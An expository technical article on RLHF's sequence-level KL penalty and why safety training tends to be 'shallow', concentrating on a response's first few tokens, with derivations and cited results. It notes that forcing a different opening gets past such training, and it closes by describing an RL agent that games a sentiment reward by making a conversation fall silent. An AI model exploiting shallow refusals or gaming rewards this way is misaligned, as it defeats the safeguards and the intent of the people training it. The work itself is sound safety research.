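# Why a sequence-level KL budget favors spending divergence on a few early tokens

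## The argument and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract from that score a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. They usually measure this change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

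Developers use this method, among others, to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers who compare models before and after safety training find that they differ mostly in the first few words of a response. One explanation is that changing a few early words is enough to produce a refusal and adds little to the divergence penalty, so nothing pushes training to change more. Part of this argument can be proved, but the rest depends on facts about rewards, models and optimizers that could have been different.

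### Tokens, prefixes and nats

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the response so far, together called the prefix, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its own prefix. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for text, starts from this factorization. An early token stays in every later prefix, so a response that opens with "I cannot" must continue from those words.

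To compute the KL divergence of one distribution from another, draw outcomes from the first, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome, and average. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Suppose that the next token can only be "yes" or "no", that the old model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the new model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence of the new model from the old one is

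0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The divergence between two identical distributions is zero. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, and averaging over the old model's samples would give 0.511 nats here. RLHF averages over the new model's samples, so a response the new model never produces adds nothing to the total.

The yes/no figure is a per-token KL, the divergence between two next-token distributions after a given prefix. The RLHF objective penalizes the sequence KL, which is the same quantity for distributions over whole responses.

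### The objective, and why a penalty implies a budget

The earlier copy from which RLHF measures the move is the reference model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the strong, general model from the previous training stage, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is often the product of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written example answers. It need not be the base model, the pretrained model before any safety training. Write π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model, x for the prompt, y for the response and r for the reward. RLHF then maximizes

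E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that π writes, and the KL term averages over the same prompts. The coefficient beta (β) is the price in reward of one nat of sequence KL. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out what happens without the second term: the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response and writes nothing else. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted the penalty to keep the model in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. (Practice differs where a program can check the answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, says that such training has its own conventions for regularization.)

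The model that maximizes this objective has a known form, which both Korbak and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues give:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal model reweights the reference model's responses by exponentiated reward, and a lower beta makes the reweighting sharper.

The objective penalizes KL without limiting it, but each value of beta implies a limit. Suppose the best model at some beta has a sequence KL of K nats. That model also has the highest expected reward of any model within K nats of the reference model. If another model in that range had a higher expected reward, its penalty would be no larger, so it would score higher on the objective than the best model, which is impossible. K is therefore the KL budget that this beta implies. In the yes/no example, suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no"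 earns 0. At a beta of 1, the optimal model says "yes" 73% of the time and has a KL of 0.11 nats from the reference model. At 0.5 it says "yes" 88% of the time, with a KL of 0.33 nats, and at 0.25 it says "yes" 98% of the time, with a KL of 0.60 nats.

A KL budget also determines a corresponding penalty. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same reweighted distribution from a fixed KL limit, with the strength of the reweighting set so that the divergence equals the limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives estimators for the KL and the reward gain at the optimum for any penalty, using only samples from the untrained model.

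A given beta implies a particular KL budget only at the optimum, so a run that stops short of the optimum can end at a different divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and used a controller to adjust beta. The controller raised beta when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for training the model to write vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of about 24 tokens.

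### "Spending" KL

The language of spending comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of what happens when a language model is trained too hard against an imperfect reward model. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimized language models against these imperfect copies while tracking the large model's scores. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has a sequence KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for comparable optimization, and in reporting this Gao and colleagues described KL as "a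 resource to be spent".

They also inferred that some changes to a model add divergence without affecting the reward, while very small, well-aimed changes could alter its behavior a great deal within a small KL budget. This is an early form of the argument about refusals, though it concerns models in general and is not about token positions.

The word "budget" has been ambiguous from the start. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself, so in most of the paper KL is measured but not limited by the objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) likewise uses a KL budget to measure optimization effort. A KL penalty or cap in the objective can shape training, unlike a total computed afterwards, but the two are easy to confuse because both are called a budget.

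### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term shallow safety alignment for safety training that changes a model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, enough to induce a basic refusal. They contrast it with deep safety alignment, under which a model can recover by refusing after harmful text has begun. They plotted the per-token KL between chat models and their base models along harmful answers and noted that most of the KL "budget" for safety goes to the first few tokens, wording they credit to Gao and colleagues in a footnote. The worry is that anyone who can force a different opening gets past the safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models over multi-turn conversations, still treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

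Their "budget" is the total divergence measured on finished models. It includes every change from the base model to the chat model, including those made by supervised fine-tuning, whose standard loss has no KL penalty. The remark describes where the divergence is, but doesn't establish whether a penalty on divergence caused that pattern.

### The four premises

The argument that the price did put it there has four premises.

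1. Sequence KL is a plain sum over tokens. A nat at the first token costs exactly as much as a nat at the three-hundredth.
2. A few early tokens decide whether the response is a refusal, and with that they decide most of the safety reward.
3. Once a refusal has begun, the reference model continues it unaided. The trained model can keep the reference model's probabilities from there on, so later tokens cost nothing.
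4. Training finds this cheap solution.

The conclusion is that divergence gathers on early tokens.

Writing the sequence-level KL as a sum over tokens is a mathematical identity for any two models that generate text token by token, provided the average is over the trained model's own responses. The other claims in the list could be false for some models or rewards.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) makes the claim that early tokens decide exact by defining the harm horizon, the smallest number k such that the first k tokens already settle how harmful the complete response will be. Young proves what follows if the horizon is short, and offers the opening words of a refusal as the typical case without measuring how often the case holds. Qi and colleagues provide some evidence. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began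 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This shows that the model announces its refusals at once after safety training, but not that the reward had to depend on those words, since a response can open with an apology and then comply, or explain for a paragraph before it declines.

The claim that the reference model continues a refusal once it has begun has better support. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then measured the probability that two base models gave to each next token of these responses. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the opening tokens and then stayed high, at around 0.5. Their theorem assumes a probability near 1, and they present the measurement as evidence for a weaker version of that assumption.

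The argument about KL divergence does not require the reference model to be nearly certain of each next token. A trained model that copies the reference model's next-token distribution adds no divergence, however spread out that distribution is. The reference model may spread its probability over twenty ways of finishing an apology, as long as nearly all of them remain refusals and keep the reward. When Qi and colleagues forced base models to open with a refusal, the models mostly went on to refuse. Both results concern base models, however, and the premise is about the reference model, which may be a different checkpoint.

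Whether training finds the solution that needs the least KL is the most doubtful of the four. In one experiment with an artificial sentiment reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best achievable reward at each KL. After two million training samples their models still fell well short of it, though longer training largely closed the gap. Reinforcement learning also used a lot of KL in Gao and colleagues' comparison, which is further reason not to assume that training uses KL efficiently. But Gao and colleagues also found that turning on the KL penalty raised the score a model could reach at a given KL, as measured by the reward model it trained against, so penalizing divergence does seem to make optimization somewhat more efficient. They warn that their results on the penalty may be sensitive to training settings, and neither paper looked at which tokens the divergence fell on.

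### What the budget permits and what it causes

The conclusion has two readings, and discussions of shallow alignment slide between them easily.

On the permissive reading, the penalty allows a model that refuses reliably within a small KL budget while departing from the reference model only in its opening tokens. This follows because sequence-level KL is a sum over tokens, the early tokens strongly influence whether the model refuses, and the reference model can continue a refusal once it has begun. The argument needs no assumption about optimizers, and it does not show that any training run will produce such a model.

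On the causal reading, the KL penalty makes safety-trained models concentrate their divergence in the first few tokens, and under a different penalty, or none, the divergence would spread further into the response. The best support for this comes from the training objective. If two models have equal reward but one has an extra nat of divergence on its later tokens, that model scores lower by exactly beta, the penalty's coefficient. So if changes to later tokens don't increase the reward, the optimal model doesn't make them.

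That shows that the penalty encourages concentration, but several accounts suggest that concentration would occur even without it. Lyu and colleagues derive that learning concentrates on early tokens in supervised fine-tuning, using a loss with no KL term. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the concentration to training dynamics, in which the learning signal decays across token positions. Qi and colleagues themselves attributed it to the lack of any notion of depth in training, rather than to the divergence penalty. They argued that people do not naturally write examples that refuse halfway through a harmful answer, and that a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

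Young argues that shallow alignment is optimal under expected harm plus sequence KL, but the KL penalty plays a smaller part in the argument than this suggests. The central theorem is that tokens beyond the harm horizon contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. It does not involve the KL term, so those tokens would receive no safety signal even without the penalty. The penalty adds a pull toward the base model, which matters in a real network because all positions share the same weights, and a change learned at the opening could otherwise leak into the rest of the response.

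## How sequence KL adds up token by token

Premise 1 was that sequence KL is a plain sum over tokens, and its proof takes only a few lines.

### The chain rule

Write y_t for the token at position t and y_<t for the response tokens before it. Each model's probability for a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum:

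ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ_t ln [ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ].

Sequence KL is the average of the left-hand side over responses that the trained model writes. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which leaves one average to work out for each position. Fix the prefix first and average over the next token alone. The trained model draws that token from π(· | x, y_<t), so by definition the result is the per-token KL after that prefix. Then average over prefixes, which the trained model has also written. Adding up the positions gives

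KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = Σ_t E_{y_<t ∼ π} [ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ) ].

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state the identity in this form. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, handle responses of different lengths by treating the end of a response as one more token, after which only the same end token can follow. Both models then give that repeated token a probability of 1, so its log-ratio is ln 1 = 0 and positions past the end add nothing. The first end token still contributes a log-ratio to the sum, like any other token.

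The proof requires the reference model to give some probability to every token the trained model might write, since otherwise the divergence is infinite. It holds even if tokens depend on each other and the trained model has moved far from the reference. In practice, there are too many possible responses to compute the sum exactly, so training code estimates it from samples.

### A two-branch example

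Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is either R, which might open a refusal, or C, which might open a compliant answer. The second is a or b. The reference model picks R with probability 0.1, then picks a or b with equal probability. The trained model picks R with probability 0.9. After R, it still picks a or b with equal probability, but after C, it picks a with probability 0.9.

There are only four possible responses, so the sequence KL can come straight from the definition:

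| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Trained probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R a | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.197 | 0.989 |
| R b | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.197 | 0.989 |
| C a | 0.45 | 0.09 | −1.609 | −0.145 |
| C b | 0.45 | 0.01 | −3.807 | −0.038 |

The last column adds up to 1.795 nats. The log-ratio is negative for the two responses that the trained model writes less often than before. An estimate from a few samples can therefore be negative, as Amini and colleagues point out, although the true divergence never is.

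The chain rule reaches the same total by position. The first choice costs

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.758 nats.

After R the two models agree, so the per-token KL there is zero. After C the trained model's probabilities have shifted as in the yes/no example, giving a per-token KL of 0.368 nats. But the trained model reaches C only one time in ten, so this adds 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 nats. The total is 1.758 + 0.037 = 1.795 nats.

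### The same price at every position

The sum gives every position t the same coefficient. If the models agreed on 299 tokens before the choice between R and C, that choice would still add 1.758 nats. Length affects the total only because some responses end early. If half of the trained model's responses have stopped before token 300, a one-nat divergence at that token after every remaining prefix adds half a nat to the total.

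So the chain rule does not favor early tokens, because a given amount of divergence counts equally toward the total at every position. Any preference for diverging early has to come from the reward and from how the reference model continues, which premises 2 and 3 cover.

Sequence KL counts a nat of divergence the same at every token, so small changes at many tokens can add up to a large total. A divergence of 0.01 nats is hardly noticeable at any one token, but over 300 tokens it comes to 3 nats, well above the 1.758 nats needed to raise R from 10% to 90%. A slight change of style throughout a long answer can therefore use more of the budget than reversing the choice that opens it.

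### The weight of a prefix

The next-token KL after each prefix is weighted by the probability that the trained model writes that prefix, regardless of how often the reference model writes it. In the example, the reference model takes branch C nine times out of ten, but the trained model takes it only one time in ten, so the change after C adds 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 nats to the sequence KL. The same change after R would add 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331 nats, nine times as much. Changes after harmful openings likewise add little if a safety-trained model has almost stopped writing those openings.

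The weights also explain how a single early change can alter a whole response without adding more KL later. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.9 made "R a" and "R b" nine times as likely. If each branch went on for another 300 tokens, every response beginning with R would still be nine times as likely as before, as long as the trained model copied the reference model after R. The first token contributes the full log-ratio of each such response, ln 9, and the later tokens add nothing, even though the change to the first token leads to different text.

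*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early token adds its own KL and also changes which prefixes come later, which affects how much KL any later divergence adds. In the example, if the first choice had stayed as it was in the reference model, the change after C would add 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331 nats. Moving the first choice to R adds 1.758 nats but reduces the later contribution by 0.294, to 0.037. If the trained model had instead changed its choice after R, the same move would have increased the later contribution by 0.294.

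For this reason, each token's weight in the exact gradient of sequence KL, as derived by Yao and colleagues, includes a term with the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, describe this term as penalizing each token for the divergence of later tokens. They recommend omitting it when training models on long reasoning, where they found that it did not help.

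The total still counts each per-token KL only once. The complication is mild for refusals. If the trained model copies the reference model after a refusal has begun, that branch adds no further KL, and moving probability onto it can only reduce the amount that divergence on other branches adds to the total.

### The opposite direction

The same proof applies to KL( π_ref ‖ π ), where the two models are exchanged. This KL is also an unweighted sum of per-token KLs over positions, but it averages over prefixes and next tokens from the reference model instead of π.

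In the example, the first choice also adds 1.758 nats in this direction, but only because the two models' probabilities there are mirror images. The change after C now has a per-token KL of 0.511 nats, as in the yes/no example with the order reversed. The reference model reaches C nine times out of ten, so the change adds 0.460 nats. That is 21% of the 2.218-nat total, compared with 2% when the trained model writes the prefixes. A penalty in this direction would be large for changes to text that the reference model often writes, even if the trained model had stopped writing it.

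When the trained model has hardly moved, the two directions of KL nearly agree. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with two penalties, one for each direction, whose gradients followed that direction at the level of single tokens. Both penalties gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL, and Tang and Munos suspect this was because the divergence was small. Turning a compliant answer into a refusal is different because it requires a large change at one position, which gives the later prefixes very different probabilities under the two models.

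Papers are inconsistent in how they name the two directions of KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls the standard penalty the reverse KL, as most recent papers do, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the opposite order. It is safer to check which distribution comes first and where the prefixes come from.

| Method | Divergence | Source of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
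| RLHF with a KL penalty in the reward | KL( trained ‖ reference ) | the trained model |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | KL( trained ‖ reference ), as intended | the trained model |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | KL( trained ‖ reference ), in the underlying objective | a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | KL( data ‖ trained ) | the training data |
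| On-policy distillation | KL( student ‖ teacher ) | the student model |

Zhang and Ba give OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, as their example of a KL penalty in the reward. They also count DPO, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, among the methods that use sequence KL. GRPO scores several responses to a prompt against one another and applies its KL penalty token by token, though its usual code follows the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher on responses the student writes.

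Supervised fine-tuning differs from the others in more than direction. Its loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the example answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write out the standard decomposition:

loss = KL( data ‖ π ) + entropy of the data.

The entropy term does not depend on the model, so reducing the loss reduces the KL. The chain rule applies here too, with prefixes from the written examples. But the loss measures distance from the data rather than from the reference model, so supervised fine-tuning has no KL budget. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can end arbitrarily far from the original model, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends toward solutions with little KL from the original model.

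The whole RLHF objective, reward included, can also be written as a divergence. Recall that the optimal model π* is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), so ln π* = ln π_ref + r/β − ln Z. Substituting this into KL( π ‖ π* ) and multiplying by −β gives

E[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = −β · KL( π ‖ π* ) + β ln Z.

Maximizing the objective therefore means bringing the trained model close to π*, with the average again taken over responses that the trained model writes. The penalty is not the only cause of this weighting. Expected reward is also averaged over the trained model's own responses, so a prefix that the model rarely writes has little influence on training even when β is zero.

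Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the source of the samples can matter more than the KL penalty. They trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05 and at zero, and measured how much performance on other tasks fell. Except for the Llama models on instruction following, the penalty had little effect on the balance between what the models gained and lost. The researchers attribute the low forgetting to training on the model's own responses. This shows that an effect that seems to come from the KL penalty can have another source. But forgetting is different from where divergence falls within a response, and none of the three training tasks taught refusal, so the study doesn't settle what makes safety training shallow.

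Anyone who measures per-token divergence between finished models also has to choose the prefixes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares models before and after reinforcement learning on responses generated by the model after training, which matches the weighting in sequence KL. But it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This measure is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, but it lacks KL's chain rule, so adding its values over positions does not give the divergence between whole responses. Qi and colleagues measured per-token KL, but on a fixed set of harmful answers, so the value they report at each position is not that position's share of the sequence KL.

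## The least divergence that turns compliance into refusal

The chain rule gives the KL divergence produced by any particular set of changes to a model, but not the least divergence needed for a particular result, such as refusing a harmful request 99% of the time. That minimum depends only on how often the reference model already refuses, and it is usually a few nats. Whether a model can get close to it by changing only its opening words depends on premise 3, that the reference model continues a refusal on its own.

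### The lower bound

Take one prompt and sort all possible responses into refusals (R) and non-refusals (N). Let p be the probability that the reference model refuses and q the probability that the trained model does. However the trained model gets from p to q, its sequence KL satisfies

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≥ q ln( q / p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q) / (1 − p) ).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two yes/no distributions, one for whether each model refuses. The inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, by which discarding part of an outcome never increases the KL divergence. Here we discard everything about a response except whether it is a refusal.

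The proof splits each response's probability into two factors. Write π(y|R) for the share of the trained model's refusals that consists of the particular response y. The trained model then writes y with probability q · π(y|R), and the reference model writes it with probability p · π_ref(y|R). The log-ratio for that response is

ln( q / p ) + ln [ π(y|R) / π_ref(y|R) ].

Non-refusals work the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p. Averaging over the trained model's responses gives

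KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = q ln( q / p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q) / (1 − p) )
  + q · KL( π(·|R) ‖ π_ref(·|R) ) + (1 − q) · KL( π(·|N) ‖ π_ref(·|N) ).

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with unreliable graders, uses the same split for correct and incorrect answers. The terms on the second line are KL divergences, so they cannot be negative, and dropping them gives the bound.

The trained model's divergence equals the lower bound if and only if both of those terms are zero. This requires the relative probabilities among refusals, and among non-refusals, to be the same as in the reference model. In the two-token example above, the 1.758 nats for the first choice equal the lower bound for raising R from 10% to 90%. The other 0.037 nats came from the change after C, which did not make R more likely.

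### What the switch costs

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time and training raises this to 99%. The least possible cost is

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.549 − 0.046 = 4.50 nats.

If the reference model refuses 30% of the time, reaching 99% takes only 1.14 nats. For refusal every time, q = 1 and the bound becomes ln(1/p). From a start of 1%, that is 4.61 nats, only about a tenth of a nat more than reaching 99%. The required divergence also grows slowly as refusals become rarer in the reference model. If it refused once in a million responses, reaching 99% would still take only 13.6 nats.

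The optimal model for a given beta has a simple form here. Let a refusal earn a reward of 1 and anything else 0. The exponential reweighting then multiplies the probability of every refusal by e^(1/β) before rescaling, so the odds of refusing, q/(1 − q), are e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds. In logarithms,

ln [ q / (1 − q) ] = ln [ p / (1 − p) ] + 1/β.

The optimum adds 1/β to the log-odds of refusing. It multiplies the probability of every refusal by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same and the model meets the lower bound. Dymetman proves in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) that this kind of reweighting uniquely minimizes KL among distributions with the same average reward. When the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, the average reward is the probability of refusing.

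Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 99% moves its log-odds from −4.595 to 4.595, a difference of 9.19, so beta has to be 1/9.19, or about 0.109. At a beta of 0.2, the optimal model would refuse only 60% of the time.

| Reference model refuses | Least KL to reach 99% (nats) | Beta at which the optimum refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.78 | 0.087 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 0.109 |
| 15% | 1.82 | 0.158 |
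| 30% | 1.14 | 0.184 |
| 48% | 0.68 | 0.214 |

These betas assume a reward difference of 1 between refusing and not refusing. Only the ratio of this difference to beta matters, so with a difference of 5 the second row would need a beta of 0.54.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives a closed form for the highest achievable expected reward minus the KL penalty. It is β times the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(r/β). If the reference model refuses 1% of the time, refusal earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.109, the best score is 0.50. The model that achieves this score earns 0.99 in expected reward and loses 0.49 to the penalty. The reference model incurs no penalty and scores 0.01.

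### Where real models start

Base models often refuse before any safety training, so turning compliance into refusal takes less divergence. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates between 15% and 48% on harmful queries for the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Raising the rate to 99% would take at least 1.82 nats from 15% and 0.68 nats from 48%. The same study extracted small sets of components from these models, each with less than 1% of the parameters, that refused every harmful test query when run in isolation. Switching the components off made the models considerably more harmful. So the ability to refuse seems to exist after pretraining, and safety training has to make the models use it more often.

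In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), the base Llama-3.1-8B refused 47.5% of 200 harmful requests and the instruction-tuned version refused 96.0%, a change that needs at least 0.57 nats of divergence. The actual divergence between the two models is surely much larger, since instruction tuning changes much besides refusals. Among the other base models, Ministral refused 29.5% and Qwen 97.5%. The paper suggests that developers may now filter pretraining data for safety or include safety examples in it. Its figure for Qwen is far above the range in *SafeEvo*, so the starting rate evidently depends a lot on the model version, the requests and what counts as a refusal.

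Calculating the minimum divergence from an average refusal rate can also miss most of it, because nearly all of the required divergence comes from prompts that the reference model almost always answers. Suppose a reference model refuses half of the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Raising the refusal rate to 99% on every prompt requires no change for the first half and 4.50 nats for each prompt in the second half, an average of 2.25 nats per prompt. The same calculation using the model's average refusal rate of 50% gives only 0.64 nats.

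### Comparing the switch with a diffuse change

A model could also go from 1% to 99% refusals while differing from the reference model by 0.05 nats at each of 300 tokens. Its sequence KL would be 15 nats, more than three times the minimum. The additional 10.5 nats must come from changes to the text within refusals or within non-refusals, because the exact formula has no other terms that could account for them. If the reward depends only on refusing, those changes add no reward, and at a beta of 0.109 they add a KL penalty of 1.14, which is more than the reward for a refusal.

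This comparison shows how much divergence a diffuse change can waste, but it does not prove that early changes need less divergence than late ones. The divergence could as easily be 0.015 nats per token, which over 300 tokens comes to the minimum of 4.50. A model could meet the bound that way if the reference model's responses turned toward or away from refusal a little at each token. The bound does not depend on token position. It sets the minimum total divergence for any method of reaching 99% refusal, and that divergence falls wherever the reference model's text settles whether the response refuses.

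### Do base models continue a refusal unaided?

Suppose the reference model always refuses after a certain opening and never refuses without it. A trained model can then raise the probability of that opening from 1% to 99% and copy the reference model everywhere else, for a total KL divergence of 4.50 nats. If the reference model refuses only 84% of the time after the opening, a trained model that copies it from there will also refuse in only 84% of those responses. Researchers can therefore measure how well Premise 3 holds.

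Qi and colleagues wrote the first words of the response themselves and let a base model continue. They used the 330 harmful instructions mentioned earlier, which make up the HEx-PHI benchmark, and had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs from the two base models.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
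| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A trained model would get the same percentages if it always used the given opening and then copied the base model. Without a forced opening, the safety-trained Llama model produced no harmful outputs, and 2.1% of the safety-trained Gemma model's outputs were harmful. When the base Gemma model's response was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", it was thus about as safe as the safety-trained Gemma model.

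The percentages measure harm rather than refusal. A base model can avoid harm by rambling or repeating the question, and 31.4% of Llama's outputs were harmless even with no forced opening. The table does not show how many of the harmless outputs were refusals, though this may not matter much for a reward model that mainly penalizes harmful content.

Safety training changes several tokens and not just one, partly because a response can still turn harmful after "I cannot". The first token, "I", can begin a compliant answer as easily as a refusal. Even "I cannot" can continue with "believe how easy this is", and the base Llama model still produced harmful text after those two words 16.4% of the time. A model that changed nothing after them would produce harmful text at the same rate. Reducing that rate to 1% needs at least another 0.14 nats on responses with that opening, a small increase for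 a drop of 15 percentage points. Compliance is less likely after longer refusal openings. The base Llama model's harm rate fell from 14.4% after "I apologize" to 2.1% once "but I cannot" followed. By this argument, divergence should extend over the first several words and shrink as the refusal becomes secure.

Forcing every refusal to open with one exact phrase, however, takes more divergence than refusing requires. Always using an opening takes a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the opening's probability under the reference model, and each added word can only lower p. Qi and colleagues do not report how often the base models write these openings on their own. If a phrase begins one in ten of the reference model's refusals, using it for every refusal adds about 2.3 nats per refusal. Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 99% would then take 6.78 nats instead of 4.50.

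The safety-trained models have very uniform openings. Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases, about as often as Llama-2-7B-Chat used its two stock phrases. If their reference models refused in more varied ways, some of the divergence came from making the wording more uniform, which did not make a refusal more likely. But supervised fine-tuning may already have taught the reference models these phrases, in which case the uniformity added no divergence in the later RL stage.

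There is a theoretical reason to expect some narrowing. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as beta approaches zero the ideal solution becomes the "filtered model", which is the reference model with every failing response removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. For refusals, this is the 4.61-nat solution that always refuses in the reference model's own words. A real network usually cannot represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman argues that lowering beta then tends to push training toward a small number of successful outputs, because a near-perfect success rate comes to matter more than keeping the original variety. In the paper's toy example, which has five possible outputs, three of them valid, one candidate stays close to the filtered model and is valid 93% of the time, while another puts most of its probability on one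 output and is valid 98% of the time. At a low enough beta, the second scores better on the objective. The least-KL solution is therefore useful for judging trained models, but it does not predict what training will produce.

Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the forced-opening table on newer base models. Lyu and colleagues come closest, since one of their two base models was the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Their result is consistent with premise 3, but they measured the probability of fixed refusal texts, not the harmfulness of the model's own responses.

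### Large changes of behavior for few nats

Refusals are one case of a general weakness in KL limits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a small sequence KL can allow a complete change of behavior when the reference model is an idealized imitator of a trusted person. This imitator is a mixture of all the programs that could have produced the person's past actions, with more weight on shorter programs.

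The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a partner that acts identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues nearly the highest possible reward. Both programs fit past data equally well, so the imitator must keep giving the partner some weight. That weight depends on the length of the extra code, which is short if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Adopting a behavior that already has weight w in a mixture requires at most ln(1/w) nats of KL divergence, however long the behavior lasts. More training data does not shrink the partner's weight as long as the event remains new, so the person's own caution provides little protection.

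Cohen and colleagues also tried this with a real language model. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, wrote the student's lines in a conversation, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent earned a reward for positive sentiment in each student reply. It could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens, a limit the researchers built into the network. They had first tried a fixed penalty per token, but a weak penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a good strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning.

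The strategy it found was for the teacher to say nothing. The student then tends to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The 20-nat agents spent much of their budget on the first few empty responses, after which Mixtral continued the pattern with little further divergence. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode and used divergence only once. The 10-nat agents could not guarantee silence, but they spent almost their whole budget on making it likely. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time. In longer episodes with the same total budget, empty responses were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

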